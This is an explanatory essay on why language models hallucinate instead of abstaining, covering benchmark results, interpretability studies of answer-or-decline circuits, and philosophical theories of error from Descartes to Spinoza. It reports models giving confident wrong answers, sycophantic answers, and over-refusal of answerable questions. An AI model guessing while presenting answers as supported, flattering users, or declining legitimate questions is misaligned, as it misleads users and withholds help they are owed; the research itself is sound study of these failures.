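According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score and Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy, but Fable gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini. Fable answers wrongly, rather than abstaining, on about two thirds of the questions it doesn't get right. The current leaders answer far more questions correctly than the 2025 models did, yet some still rarely abstain on the questions they can't answer.

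A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by abstaining on everything, so a low rate doesn't prove good judgement. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate on the older questions, at 1%. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that never answered would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested in 2025.

These results do not show why models guess. A model that answers wrongly after being told to abstain when unsure may have no internal signal of uncertainty, or the signal may be too weak to change its answer.

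### What an instruction to abstain can change

A model that stops answering unanswerable questions when told to abstain must have had some way to recognise them. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) tested an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. Of the 50 test questions, 40 called for abstention because the accompanying text was missing, irrelevant or contradictory. The instruction reduced unwarranted answers from 30% to 0% of all questions for GPT-4o, and from 50% to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o also abstained on one of the ten answerable questions.

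Hintsanen interprets hallucination as a misclassification at output, in which the model presents a guess as if evidence supported it. The experiment suggests that these models could often detect insufficient evidence but didn't abstain by default. However, the experiment is small, and comparing a question with a short text is easier for a model than detecting a gap in its stored knowledge. Kirichenko and colleagues also improved abstention with a prompt that described when to abstain, but they doubt that prompting fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

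Hintsanen also tested an external check that blocked answers with low support. The check combined agreement between repeated answers, stability when the question was reworded, and word overlap with the supplied text. GPT-4o still answered seven of the ten questions whose sources contradicted each other, because it consistently chose one source and repeated its wording.

### When a familiar name suppresses "I don't know"

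How a model internally recognises names may help explain why it answers when it should abstain. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the features in Gemma 2 that distinguish known from unknown names. Strengthening the features for unknown names made the chat model decline questions about known people and things. Strengthening the features for known names made it invent facts about unknown ones.

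The researchers found these features using the base model, but the features also affected refusals in the tuned chat model. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have connected an existing distinction between known and unknown names to whether the model answers or declines.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced parts of the model with a more interpretable substitute and traced how its features influence one another. Features associated with being unable to answer are active by default when a user asks a question, but features for known names suppress them, which allows the model to answer. Claude says that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the features for known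 answers, Claude said that Batkin played chess.

The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a well-known one that he did not write. According to the researchers, his name was familiar enough to suppress the default even though the model could not recall one of his papers. Similarly, a model that recognises Ilse Marwick's name from texts about Vienna might name a city when asked where she died, even if it never learned the answer.

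This failure is at least partly a fault of representation, not just a bad decision based on good information. The features track whether the model recognizes the name, but the right decision depends on whether it has learned the particular fact. Familiarity is too coarse a signal for that decision, and relying on it leads to false answers. False associations are a further difficulty because they mostly involve familiar subjects, and training models to refuse the questions that prompt them has had limited success.

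The interventions show that these features can influence whether a model declines, but not how many ordinary false answers the features cause. Finding that out would require measuring the features across a large sample of errors and testing whether suppressing the features for known names prevents the false answers without also blocking correct ones.

### The margin between answering and abstaining

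In a more general study of the decision to answer, Nguyen and colleagues tested ten instruction-tuned models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, and half of each set had an answer. KUQ mixes ordinary questions with ones about unsolved problems and future events. SQuAD 2.0 pairs each question with a passage that may not contain the answer. MuSiQue questions require combining several documents, and the unanswerable ones are missing one of those documents.

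The researchers identified 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. For a question *x*, the commit–abstain margin is

Δ(*x*) = (highest logit of any answer token) − (highest logit of any abstention token)

A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and a negative margin predicts that it will abstain. This prediction matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases, so the margin nearly always predicts the decision before the model writes anything.

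The next table averages the results over the ten models. The AUROC measures how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

| Dataset | Margin's AUROC | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |
| All three | 0.81 | 27% | 29% |

The models answered 27% of the unanswerable questions, even though their margins were usually lower on these than on answerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues describe these answers as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. But the models also declined 29% of the answerable questions, so they had no general bias towards answering. On MuSiQue, they were much more likely to decline an answerable question than to answer an unanswerable one.

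Some of the errors may not be errors. A model that can't combine the documents in a MuSiQue question may be right to decline it, even if a better model could answer. The researchers also give an example from SQuAD in which the question assumes that many key figures of some party returned to parliament. The passage says that many of Labour's did not. Ministral 3B corrected the false assumption by replying that Labour's key figures did not return, but the study counts this as an unsupported answer. AbstentionBench would count a reply that points out a false premise as an abstention.

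### How gating finds the components behind the decision

Each attention head and feed-forward layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the researchers could divide the margin among them:

Δ(*x*) = κ(*x*) + Σ *v*ₖ(*x*), where *v*ₖ(*x*) = *d*(*x*) · *c*ₖ(*x*)

Here *c*ₖ is what component *k* adds to the last token's state, *d* is the fixed vector *u*(*v*) for the leading answer token minus the one for the leading abstention token, and κ is the sum of the remaining terms. A positive *v*ₖ pushes towards answering and a negative one towards abstaining.

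For example, Llama 3.2 3B answered "yes" to a question about whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The dataset classifies this as an open research question, so the model should have abstained. Its margin in favor of answering was +7.94, and a single feed-forward layer contributed +8.27. Subtracting that contribution would leave a margin of −0.33, which slightly favors abstaining.

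A component that contributes a lot on one question may not have the same effect on others. To find components with a consistent effect, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each of about 80 candidates per model. A gate of 1 leaves the component's output unchanged and a gate of 0 removes it. They kept the model's parameters fixed and adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.

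They then continued the adjustment in two separate runs from the same starting point, adding pressure to open every gate in one and to close every gate in the other. They called a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close it, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open it. Components whose gates followed the pressure in both runs were irrelevant.

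The relevant components, which the researchers call the Commit–Abstain Circuit, made up 2.0% to 11.8% of all components, with a median of 5.2%. The search tested only about 80 candidates, which limited the circuit's size. But in three models, testing four times as many candidates added at most two components of each type, so the circuit's small size doesn't depend much on that limit.

The names "abstention-promoting" and "commitment-promoting" are misleading because the procedure classifies a component by how its effect differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, not by whether it favours answering. In the researchers' example, a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It favours answering in both cases, and more strongly when the model should abstain, yet it counts as abstention-promoting because closing its gate improves the separation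 between the two kinds of question. By the same rule, a component that adds nothing on answerable questions and subtracts 2 on unanswerable ones counts as commitment-promoting, although a good abstention mechanism should lower the margin only on unanswerable questions, as this one does.

### Early commitment and late correction

The researchers added up the contributions layer by layer. When a model wrongly answered an unanswerable question, the total rose until about 90% of the way through the layers and then fell, but not enough for the model to abstain. When a model correctly abstained, the total also rose at first, but it dropped sharply after about 80%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that commitment builds up in earlier layers and that later corrections are often too weak to reverse it.

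The early rise can't by itself explain the false answers, because it also precedes correct abstentions. The two cases differ in what happens near the end. On average, abstention-promoting components came later than commitment-promoting ones, by 14% of the model's depth in Llama 3.1 8B but only 2% in Gemma 3 4B.

To test what the components do, the researchers removed each type in turn. They report the changes as shares of all the test questions:

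| Components removed | Abstention became answer | Answer became abstention | Change in margin's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |

Removing the so-called commitment-promoting components made the models answer far more often, although the name suggests the opposite. The gating rule explains this increase, because these components raise the margin more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. They therefore carry much of the information that separates the two, and without them the models are less able to tell them apart. Removing the same number of random components lowered the AUROC by only 0.069, so the circuit matters more than a random selection.

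Amplifying the components had effects closer to what their names suggest. Multiplying the output of commitment-promoting components by up to three reduced the share of answerable questions the model declined from 32% to 21%, but raised the share of unanswerable questions it answered from 30% to 42%. Amplifying abstention-promoting components reduced the share of unanswerable questions it answered from 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable questions it declined from 32% to 42%. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, overall accuracy stayed at about 69% in both cases, so the interventions exchanged one kind of error for the other, much as moving a threshold for answering would.

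Nguyen and colleagues also amplified the components by factors of up to 1,000. At that strength, the components that promote commitment eliminated nearly all wrongful abstentions, but those that promote abstention did not eliminate wrongful answers. They infer that the abstention-promoting components are intrinsically too weak to guarantee abstention.

A simpler explanation is that a change large enough to overwhelm the hidden state is likely to favour some answer token, whichever component causes it. Only 17 tokens count as the start of an abstention, and all others count as the start of an answer. Amplifying random components by the same factors would test this explanation.

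### What a trained policy recovers

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to decide whether each model should answer. Its inputs were the separate contributions of the circuit's components and a few summaries of those contributions. On test questions, it raised average accuracy from 69.2% to 81.4%. A similar network that used random components from outside the circuit reached only 69.4%.

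Most of the gain came from answering more of the answerable questions, as wrongful abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Because answerable and unanswerable questions were equally common, the accuracy figures imply that wrongful answers fell only from about 30% to 25%. The policy improves decisions overall, but it prevents only a small share of the unsupported answers that the study was meant to explain.

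The improvement also varied by dataset, with accuracy rising by about 22 points on KUQ, 8 on SQuAD and 7 on MuSiQue. Questions about future events or unsolved problems often have recognisable wording, so a classifier that saw only the text of the questions might do well on KUQ too. Comparing the policy with such a classifier would show how much the policy relies on the model's assessment of its own information and how much on the type of question.

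The policy also improved accuracy on two new datasets without further training, so its gains don't come only from quirks of its training data. Accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of dataset and model, by an average of 6.9 points. The gain was about 9 points on SelfAware, which, like KUQ, contains questions with no definitive answer, and 5 on HotpotQA, where misleading passages replace the relevant ones.

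### Control or knowledge

Calling these errors failures of control implies that the models had the information needed to abstain and didn't use it. The simplest such failure would be a badly placed threshold, as in the logic task where changing one threshold corrected most of a small model's errors.

A rough calculation shows how much a better threshold could help here. The margin's average AUROC on the test questions is 0.782. Suppose the margins for answerable and unanswerable questions follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are *d*′ standard deviations apart. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*, then

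AUROC = Φ(*d*′/√2), so *d*′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.782) ≈ 1.10

With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the best threshold lies halfway between the centres and gives an accuracy of

Φ(*d*′/2) ≈ Φ(0.55) ≈ 71%

The observed accuracy is 69%, so moving the threshold would correct only about 2 of the 31 errors per 100 questions. Real margins may not follow bell curves, and an average can hide differences between models. But repeating the calculation for each of the 30 model-dataset combinations, using all the questions, gives almost the same gap (74% against an observed 72%).

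The threshold matters a great deal for a few combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue, the margin has an AUROC of 0.875, which would allow an accuracy of about 79%, but the model reaches only 62%. Its threshold is too far towards abstention, so it declines 74% of the answerable questions and answers fewer than 2% of the unanswerable ones. Ministral 14B has the opposite problem on SQuAD, where it answers 52% of the unanswerable questions and declines only 5% of the answerable ones.

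The trained policy corrects about 12 of the 31 errors per 100 questions, roughly 10 more than the best single threshold. This is the best evidence for a failure of control, because the separate contributions contain information that is lost when the model adds them into one margin. But the policy was trained on questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable, and it can combine the contributions in ways the model can't. Its success therefore doesn't show whether the model could use this information without further training.

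About 19 errors per 100 questions remain. Nguyen and colleagues define unsupported commitment as answering despite internal signs that the question is unanswerable, but their evidence for those signs comes from averages over many questions. Even with an AUROC of 0.78, some unanswerable questions may produce no detectable sign. The model could be answering those questions because it lacks the information that they are unanswerable, which is as good an explanation as a failure to act on that information.

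The study also excludes false answers to questions that have a true answer, as its authors acknowledge. It applies to a model that names a city for the premiere of Marwick's non-existent opera, but not to one that wrongly says she died in Salzburg. To extend it to the second case, researchers would need to label questions by whether each model can answer them correctly, then test whether the same components distinguish the two groups.

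## Philosophical accounts that place error in judgment

A person can imagine a winged horse without being wrong, and seems to make a mistake only by believing that winged horses exist. Many philosophers have generalised from such cases and argued that all error lies in judgment, the inner act of taking something to be true, rather than in the ideas judged. Descartes gave the best-known argument for this view. Spinoza rejected it because he thought that having an idea already involves affirming it.

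### Descartes on the will and the intellect

Descartes came to the subject through a problem about God. By the fourth of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), he has concluded that a perfect being made him and would not deceive him, yet he knows that he often makes mistakes. Cottingham, in *The Intellect, the Will, and the Passions* (1988), compares this to the problem of evil, which theologians traditionally solved by blaming human free will. Descartes solves the problem of error in the same way:

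1. Ideas considered in themselves are not false. Someone who imagines a chimera really does imagine one, whether or not chimeras exist.
2. The intellect only supplies ideas. It does not affirm or deny them.
3. To judge is to affirm or deny what the intellect supplies, and this is an act of the will.
4. The intellect understands only a limited range of things, but the will can affirm or deny anything at all.
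5. People can therefore affirm things that they do not clearly and distinctly perceive, and this is how they fall into error.
6. Whatever they do perceive clearly and distinctly is true, because God is not a deceiver. Anyone who affirms only such things, and otherwise suspends judgment, will never err.

In his *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), Descartes calls a perception clear when it is present and accessible to an attentive mind. A clear perception is also distinct if it is so sharply separated from everything else that every part of it is clear. A severe pain is clear but often not distinct, because people confuse the sensation with an obscure belief about something in the part of the body that hurts.

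Descartes's example of a proper judgment is that he exists. He understood this so clearly that he could not help affirming it, although nothing outside him forced him to. But at this stage of the *Meditations* he has found no convincing reason to think that his mind is physical or that it isn't, so he ought not to judge either way. If he guessed and happened to be right, his judgment would still be at fault, because he would have misused his will and reached the truth only by chance.

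Since nobody wants to be wrong, Descartes also has to explain why people judge too soon. He blames their eagerness to find the truth, combined with ignorance of how to look for it. He adds that memory is a very common source of error. People assent again to a false claim because they remember it and wrongly believe that they once understood why it was true.

Descartes applies the rule only to the search for truth. He accepts that in everyday life people must often act on what is merely probable, and must sometimes choose between two options when neither seems more probable.

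### Ideas that are "materially false"

In the Third Meditation, Descartes maintains that strictly only judgments are true or false, but he concedes that an idea can be "materially false" if it presents an absence as if it were something real. His ideas of heat and cold are so obscure that he can't tell whether cold is a real quality or only the absence of heat. If cold is only an absence, his idea of it is materially false.

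This seems to put a fault in the idea before the will acts. In the objections that Descartes published with the *Meditations*, the theologian Antoine Arnauld argued that if cold is an absence, then an idea of something positive is not an idea of cold, and the mistake lies in judging that it is. Descartes replied that he called these ideas false because they provide material for false judgments.

According to the reply, error still lies in the judgment, but some ideas are more likely than others to lead people into it. Someone who withholds judgment about cold avoids the error but still has the defective idea that could have led to it.

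### The Stoics, Epicurus and Kant

The Stoics had distinguished having a thought from accepting it nearly two thousand years earlier. In their theory, a person receives an impression, for example that it is day, and then gives or withholds assent. Cicero reports in his *Academica* that Zeno, the school's founder, demonstrated this with his hand. An open palm stood for an impression, slightly bent fingers for assent, and a closed fist for a secure grasp of the truth. He then gripped the fist with his other hand to represent knowledge, which he thought only the wise possess.

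Unlike Descartes's ideas, Stoic impressions can themselves be false, because a rational person's impression has a content that could be stated in a sentence. But someone with a false impression makes no mistake until they assent to it. The Stoics held that a wise person assents only to impressions that come from a real object and represent it so accurately that they could not have come from anything else. The sceptic Arcesilaus argued that no impression meets this standard, so by the Stoics' own rule the wise should suspend judgment about everything. The objection also threatens Descartes, whose rule is useful only to people who can tell when their perceptions are clear and distinct.

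Epicurus went further than the Stoics by claiming that every perception is true. For example, a square tower looks round from far away. According to his followers, thin films of atoms travel from the tower to the eye and lose their corners on the way, so the observer correctly perceives a rounded image. In his *Letter to Herodotus*, Epicurus places falsehood in the opinions people add to what they perceive, such as the opinion that the tower itself is round. People can avoid this error by waiting for a closer look, which may confirm the opinion or count against it.

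Immanuel Kant similarly wrote in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that the senses do not err because they do not judge at all. He held that the understanding would not go wrong if it followed only its own laws, and that errors arise when the senses influence it unnoticed, not when the will extends beyond the intellect. Kant also pointed out that an illusion can persist after someone recognizes it. The moon looks larger near the horizon even to an astronomer, who is not deceived by it.

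### Whether people can decide what to believe

Descartes's theory seems to require doxastic voluntarism, the view that belief is subject to the will. In its direct form, the view is that people can start or stop believing something by deciding to. This is hard to accept, because if people were offered a large reward for believing that there is an elephant in the next room, they could pretend to believe it but could not form the belief for the money. Cottingham quotes the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's objection that people cannot switch their beliefs on and off at will.

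David Hume held that belief is involuntary. *The Freedom of Assent in Descartes and Hume*, one of the Gifford Lectures, contrasts this view with Descartes's. Hume was arguing against the theory that believing something means adding a further idea to those already in mind. The mind can combine its ideas as it likes, so if that theory were true, people could believe whatever they pleased.

Indirect voluntarism is more plausible. People can choose to look for evidence, test an argument or attend to an objection, and what they find then changes their beliefs. *Attention, Voluntarism, and Liberty in Descartes's Account of Judgment* (Newman, 2015) attributes this view to Descartes, arguing that for him the will directs attention to reasons, which then lead to assent, denial or suspension of judgment. *Descartes on Will and Suspension of Judgment* (Forsman) also defends an indirect reading.

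Descartes's own practice supports them. In the First Meditation, his old beliefs keep coming back out of habit, and he looks for reasons to doubt them instead of simply deciding to drop them. He considers that his senses have misled him before, that he may be dreaming, and that a powerful being may be deceiving him. Cottingham concludes that Descartes suspends assent because he recognises that his grounds are inadequate, and that the will's role was to pursue the arguments that showed this.

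Other passages suggest more direct control. In the *Principles*, Descartes says people are free to withhold assent from anything that is not certain and fully examined. In a 1645 letter, probably to the Jesuit Denis Mesland, he added that they can withhold assent even from a truth they clearly perceive, if they think it good to demonstrate their freedom this way. *Descartes' Doxastic Voluntarism* (2013) argues from his letters to Mesland that he thought people have indirect control over what they believe and direct control over whether they make or withhold a judgment.

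Scholars also disagree about what Descartes meant by freedom. Most take him to be a compatibilist, who thinks a choice can be free even if it is determined. He did write that the more strongly he inclines towards one side because he sees good reasons for it, the freer he is, and that indifference between two options is the lowest grade of freedom. Newman (2023) disputes the compatibilist reading in *Defense of a Libertarian Interpretation of Descartes' Account of Judgment* and maintains that the 1645 letter is consistent with the *Meditations*.

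The indirect reading is easier to defend when perception is unclear, which is the case that matters most for the theory of error. Descartes observes that a probable conjecture may pull him one way, but that recognising it as a mere conjecture is enough to push him the other way. It is also doubtful whether the will can affirm something for which there is no evidence. The Spinoza scholar Edwin Curley asked whether anyone could really assent to the proposition that it rained on Jupiter three hours ago, and Cottingham suspects that a "yes" would be empty words.

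### Spinoza's case against a separate act of judgment

Spinoza, in his *Ethics* (1677), denies that there is any act of will beyond ideas. His example is the affirmation that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Nobody can affirm this without the idea of a triangle. He claims that the idea of a triangle also involves this affirmation, so neither can exist or be conceived without the other. By his definition of essence, the affirmation therefore belongs to the essence of the idea and is nothing beyond it. He says he chose the example at random and concludes that the same holds for every affirmation.

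The triangle example is unusually favourable to Spinoza, because Descartes agrees that people cannot help assenting to a simple geometrical truth while they clearly perceive it. The two philosophers disagree about obscure or unsupported ideas, and an argument about triangles does not settle that disagreement. Even the claim about triangles is open to doubt, since a child can recognise triangles before learning what their angles add up to. Spinoza could answer that the child has only an incomplete idea of a triangle, but then his conclusion would cover only complete ideas.

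Spinoza also answers Descartes's claim that the will extends further than the intellect. He accepts the claim if "intellect" means only clear and distinct ideas. But he denies that the will extends further than perception in general, because people cannot affirm or deny anything they have not thought of in some way.

Spinoza holds that suspending judgment is a perception and not a free act. He answers the objection that people often do suspend judgment by saying that they are only seeing that they do not perceive something adequately. In his example, a child who thinks of a winged horse and nothing else has no idea that rules out the horse's existence, so the child will regard the horse as present and be unable to doubt it. An adult denies or doubts that the horse exists because other ideas count against it or show that the idea of the horse is inadequate. Spinoza adds that nobody thinks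 a dreamer can freely suspend judgment about what appears in the dream, though people sometimes do suspend it when they dream that they are dreaming.

Spinoza defends his view less well when he argues that perceiving a winged horse is nothing but affirming wings of a horse. Cottingham replies on Descartes's behalf that this does not answer the objection. The idea of a winged horse does attribute wings to a horse, but people can have this idea without affirming that such a horse exists.

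A Cartesian can also accept much of what Spinoza says about the child. If only reasons can dislodge a belief, a child with no reason to doubt will go on believing, and Descartes's own remarks on habit suggest this too. Cottingham therefore thinks the two philosophers were closer than Spinoza realised. They still disagree about people who see that their evidence is poor and believe anyway. Descartes can say that these people misused their power to withhold judgment, while Spinoza must say that some other idea influenced them more than their awareness that the evidence was poor.

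### Spinoza on error as a lack of knowledge

In propositions 17 and 35 of the second part of the *Ethics*, Spinoza explains error as a lack of knowledge. He can't explain it as the affirmation of an idea that contains no error if every idea already involves affirmation. In his example, people imagine that the sun is about two hundred feet away. Imagining this is not in itself a mistake, and the sun still looks near to people who have learned its true distance. Those who are mistaken don't know the true distance and don't understand why the sun looks near.

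A person can lack knowledge without being wrong, however. A child who has never wondered how far away the sun is lacks the same knowledge as someone who thinks it is two hundred feet away, but the child has no false belief. Spinoza can answer that the second person also has an image of a nearby sun and no other idea to oppose it. This answer works well for mistaken perceptions but is harder to apply to a false theory reached by a long chain of reasoning, where no single image causes the error and the person may know a great deal.

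Bennett (1986), in *Spinoza on Error*, argues that Spinoza's theory allows only false beliefs that were once true and have gone out of date. According to Spinoza, a belief is about something outside the believer when it corresponds to a state of the body that the outside thing caused. Bennett's belief that there is a keyboard on his desk would then have to correspond to a brain state caused by the keyboard's presence. If there were no keyboard, nothing could have caused that state, so he could not have the belief. Bennett suspects that Spinoza could not see how a real thing, such as a person's mind, could contain a falsehood.

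Spinoza holds that some mistakes lie in what people say or write, not in what they think. When people miscalculate, they have certain numbers in mind and different ones on the paper. He recalls hearing a man shout that his courtyard had flown into his neighbour's hen, and he did not think the man was mistaken, because his meaning was clear. Spinoza warns that people who confuse words with ideas come to believe they can will something contrary to what they think, when they have only contradicted it in words. His theory therefore separates what a person affirms from what a person says, but it does not separate affirming from understanding.

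### Gilbert's experiments on believing and rejecting

In the 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues treated the dispute as a question about the order of mental events. On what they called the Cartesian model, people first understand a statement and then accept or reject it. On the Spinozan model, they accept it in the act of understanding it, and rejecting it takes a further step. If the Cartesian model is right, interrupting people soon after they understand a statement should interfere equally with accepting true statements and rejecting false ones. If the Spinozan model is right, it should interfere mainly with rejection and leave people believing false statements.

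In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (1990), Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone showed participants statements about words in an unfamiliar language, such as "A monishna is a star", followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone sounded soon afterwards and participants had to press a button. Later, they tried to remember which statements were true. Without the interruption, they correctly identified 55% of the true statements and 55% of the false ones. With it, they identified 58% of the true statements but only 35% of the false ones, and they more often remembered false statements as true.

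In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993), Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone tested the effect on decisions. Participants read reports of two robberies, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made the first robbery sound worse and the second less serious. Participants who could concentrate largely ignored them and recommended prison terms averaging about seven years for the first robbery and six for the second. Those who had to watch for a particular digit while reading recommended about eleven years and six.

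These results do not establish that participants believed the false statements while reading them. In the first experiment, they may have forgotten some verdicts, both "true" and "false", because of the interruption and then guessed "true" more often. In the second, a vivid detail about a crime could have influenced the sentence they chose even if they did not believe it.

Later experiments found that the effect depends on the material. Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, pointed out that people learn almost nothing from finding out that a statement like Gilbert's is false. If a monishna is not a star, it could be anything else. But learning that a certain person does not own a television tells people something about that person. When a statement's falsity was informative in this way, interruption did not make participants more likely to remember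 the statement as true.

In *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read* (2009), Tobias Richter, Sascha Schroeder and Britta Wöhrmann tested whether background knowledge changes the effect. They found the effect for statements about which participants had only weak beliefs, but not when participants knew enough to see at once that a statement was false.

In *Spinoza's Error*, Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder (2013) showed participants trivia statements from three sources. One source gave only true statements, another only false ones, and the third equal numbers of both. Participants who knew in advance how reliable the sources were remembered the sources of true and false statements equally well, whether they were tested 20 minutes or a week later. This favours a model in which people mark information as true or false over one in which they mark only what is false and treat everything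 else as true.

Together, the later experiments make it unlikely that people automatically accept everything they understand. They are weaker evidence against Spinoza's own theory. He claimed that people affirm an idea unless they have another that excludes it, and people with relevant knowledge have such an idea. His theory therefore predicts what Richter and colleagues found, that knowledge allows immediate rejection. It has more difficulty explaining why some people remain neutral about an unfamiliar claim without having any idea that counts against it. Spinoza would have to say that they perceive their idea of the claim as inadequate.

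### Plato's aviary

All these accounts concern the acceptance of an idea. In Plato's *Theaetetus* (197–200), Socrates considers a different kind of error, in which people have the knowledge they need but fail to use it. He wants to explain how someone who knows both eleven and twelve could mistake one for the other. Earlier, he compared memory to a block of wax and explained some false beliefs as a mismatch between a present perception and the impressions in the wax. That explanation does not cover mistakes in arithmetic, which people can make without perceiving anything.

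Socrates therefore distinguishes possessing knowledge from having it in hand. Someone who keeps wild birds in an aviary possesses them all, but has to catch a bird before he has it in his hand. Learning is like putting birds in the aviary, and thinking is like catching one again. When asked for the sum of seven and five, a person may reach for his knowledge of twelve, which he still possesses, but catch his knowledge of eleven, as if he had caught a dove instead of a pigeon.

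Socrates then objects to his own proposal. The person who catches eleven has caught a piece of knowledge, so it is strange that having it should make him wrong. If knowledge could cause a mistake, ignorance might just as well cause people to know things. Theaetetus suggests that pieces of ignorance might be flying around among the pieces of knowledge, and that the person has caught one of those. But someone who catches a piece of ignorance believes that it is knowledge, so Socrates can ask again how he confused the two. The original puzzle returns if he knows both, and it also returns if he needs further knowledge to tell them apart, because he would need another aviary to keep that knowledge in.

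The aviary describes some ordinary mistakes well, such as calling an acquaintance by his brother's name, but it does not explain why the person accepts the wrong bird. To explain that, Plato would need to add a way of checking the bird after catching it, and the possibility that the check fails.

### When suspending judgment could prevent an error

Suppose a traveller sees a square tower in the distance and believes it is round. The accounts place the mistake at different points, so they differ on whether the traveller could have avoided it by suspending judgment. The row for Plato uses the arithmetic error instead, because the aviary does not apply to perception.

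| Account | Where the error occurs | Could suspending judgment prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Descartes | In affirming that the tower is round without perceiving this clearly and distinctly | Yes |
| Stoics | In assenting to a false impression | Yes, if the traveller can tell which impressions are reliable |
| Epicurus | In the added opinion that the tower itself is round | Yes, by waiting for a closer look |
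| Kant | In the judgment, under an unnoticed influence of the senses | Yes, although the tower would still look round |
| Spinoza | In lacking any idea that counts against the tower's being round | Only if the traveller sees that the perception is inadequate, which is not a free choice |
| Plato's aviary | In catching eleven instead of twelve | Only if the person notices that it may be the wrong catch, which the aviary does not explain |

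In practice, the traveller needs some reason to hold back, such as having been wrong about distant towers before. Someone who adds seven and five and confidently gets eleven has no such reason. Neither do the people in Descartes's example of memory, who wrongly believe that they once understood a claim. His rule can prevent their error in principle if they check whether they clearly perceive the claim's truth now, but they would have to do this for nearly everything they remember, which is far more checking than anyone could do.

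## Whether a language model does anything like judging

In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes called it inconceivable that a machine could give a meaningful answer to whatever people say to it, as even the dullest person can. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models appear to challenge this claim. But a model that answers like a person may still not judge like one. For Descartes, to judge is to accept something that could be true or false, and a person can withhold that acceptance when the matter is unclear.

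Suppose again that a user asks where Ilse Marwick died and a model answers "Vienna." Judgment could correspond to the internal signal of truth or falsehood that a probe detects, to the selection of "Vienna" over other outputs, or to the answer itself, taken as an assertion that she died there.

### Assertion and insincerity

Assertion is the least promising candidate for judgment, because Descartes treats judgment as an inner assent and not an act of speech. Liars assert things they have judged to be false, and people make many judgments they never express. Speakers can also choose the wrong words, like the man Spinoza heard shouting that his courtyard had flown into his neighbor's hen.

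If a model answers "Vienna" even though its hidden states mark that answer as false, it resembles someone who misspeaks or is insincere more than someone who judges badly. Neither comparison is exact, because insincere people intend to hide what they believe and people who misspeak meant to say something else, while a probe shows neither intention. Sycophantic answers look most like insincerity, but Ying and colleagues' truth probes barely detected them, so there is little evidence that the model still represents its original answer as true.

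Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots assert anything. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to think they do. Developers train chatbots to be informative, so informing people is arguably a function of their outputs. Chatbots also seem to do different things with words, since a falsehood matters in a factual answer but not in a requested short story. And they often defend, explain or retract their statements, as we expect of people who make assertions. The case against rests on doubts about whether chatbots understand their outputs, have beliefs and intentions, keep track of what their listeners think, or fall under the norms that govern assertion.

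Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, use these norms to argue against the view that chatbots make assertions. They argue that a speaker who asserts must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and that others must be able to sanction the speaker. Models trained to give correct answers may meet the first requirement but fail the second. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, a sanction works only if other people track the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. A thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints meets the first two conditions but not the third, because it has no interests. Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests.

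Williams and Bayne reply that such arguments show only that chatbots partly have some features of an asserter. They call chatbots "proto-asserters" and compare them with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks what she did that day. They also deny that a chatbot speaks for a person or company in the way a child speaks for her father when he sends her to buy flour. Their reason is that it is usually unclear whose assertion the chatbot would be making. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also rejects the idea that chatbots speak for a person or company, and argues that either chatbots do not speak or people must broaden their notion of responsibility to include them.

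This debate does little to show where an error arises. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, "She died in Vienna" is not a false assertion, but it is still a false output with the same internal cause. If they are wrong, it is a false assertion, but it could still either express a false belief or contradict a true one.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that "bullshit" is the most accurate and useful word for the falsehoods that language models produce. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who applied it to speakers who don't care whether what they say is true, unlike liars, who want to hide the truth. The description fits the first stage of training, which rewards likely text whether or not it is true. It fits later training less well, because a score that rewards only correct answers depends on truth, even if it encourages guessing.

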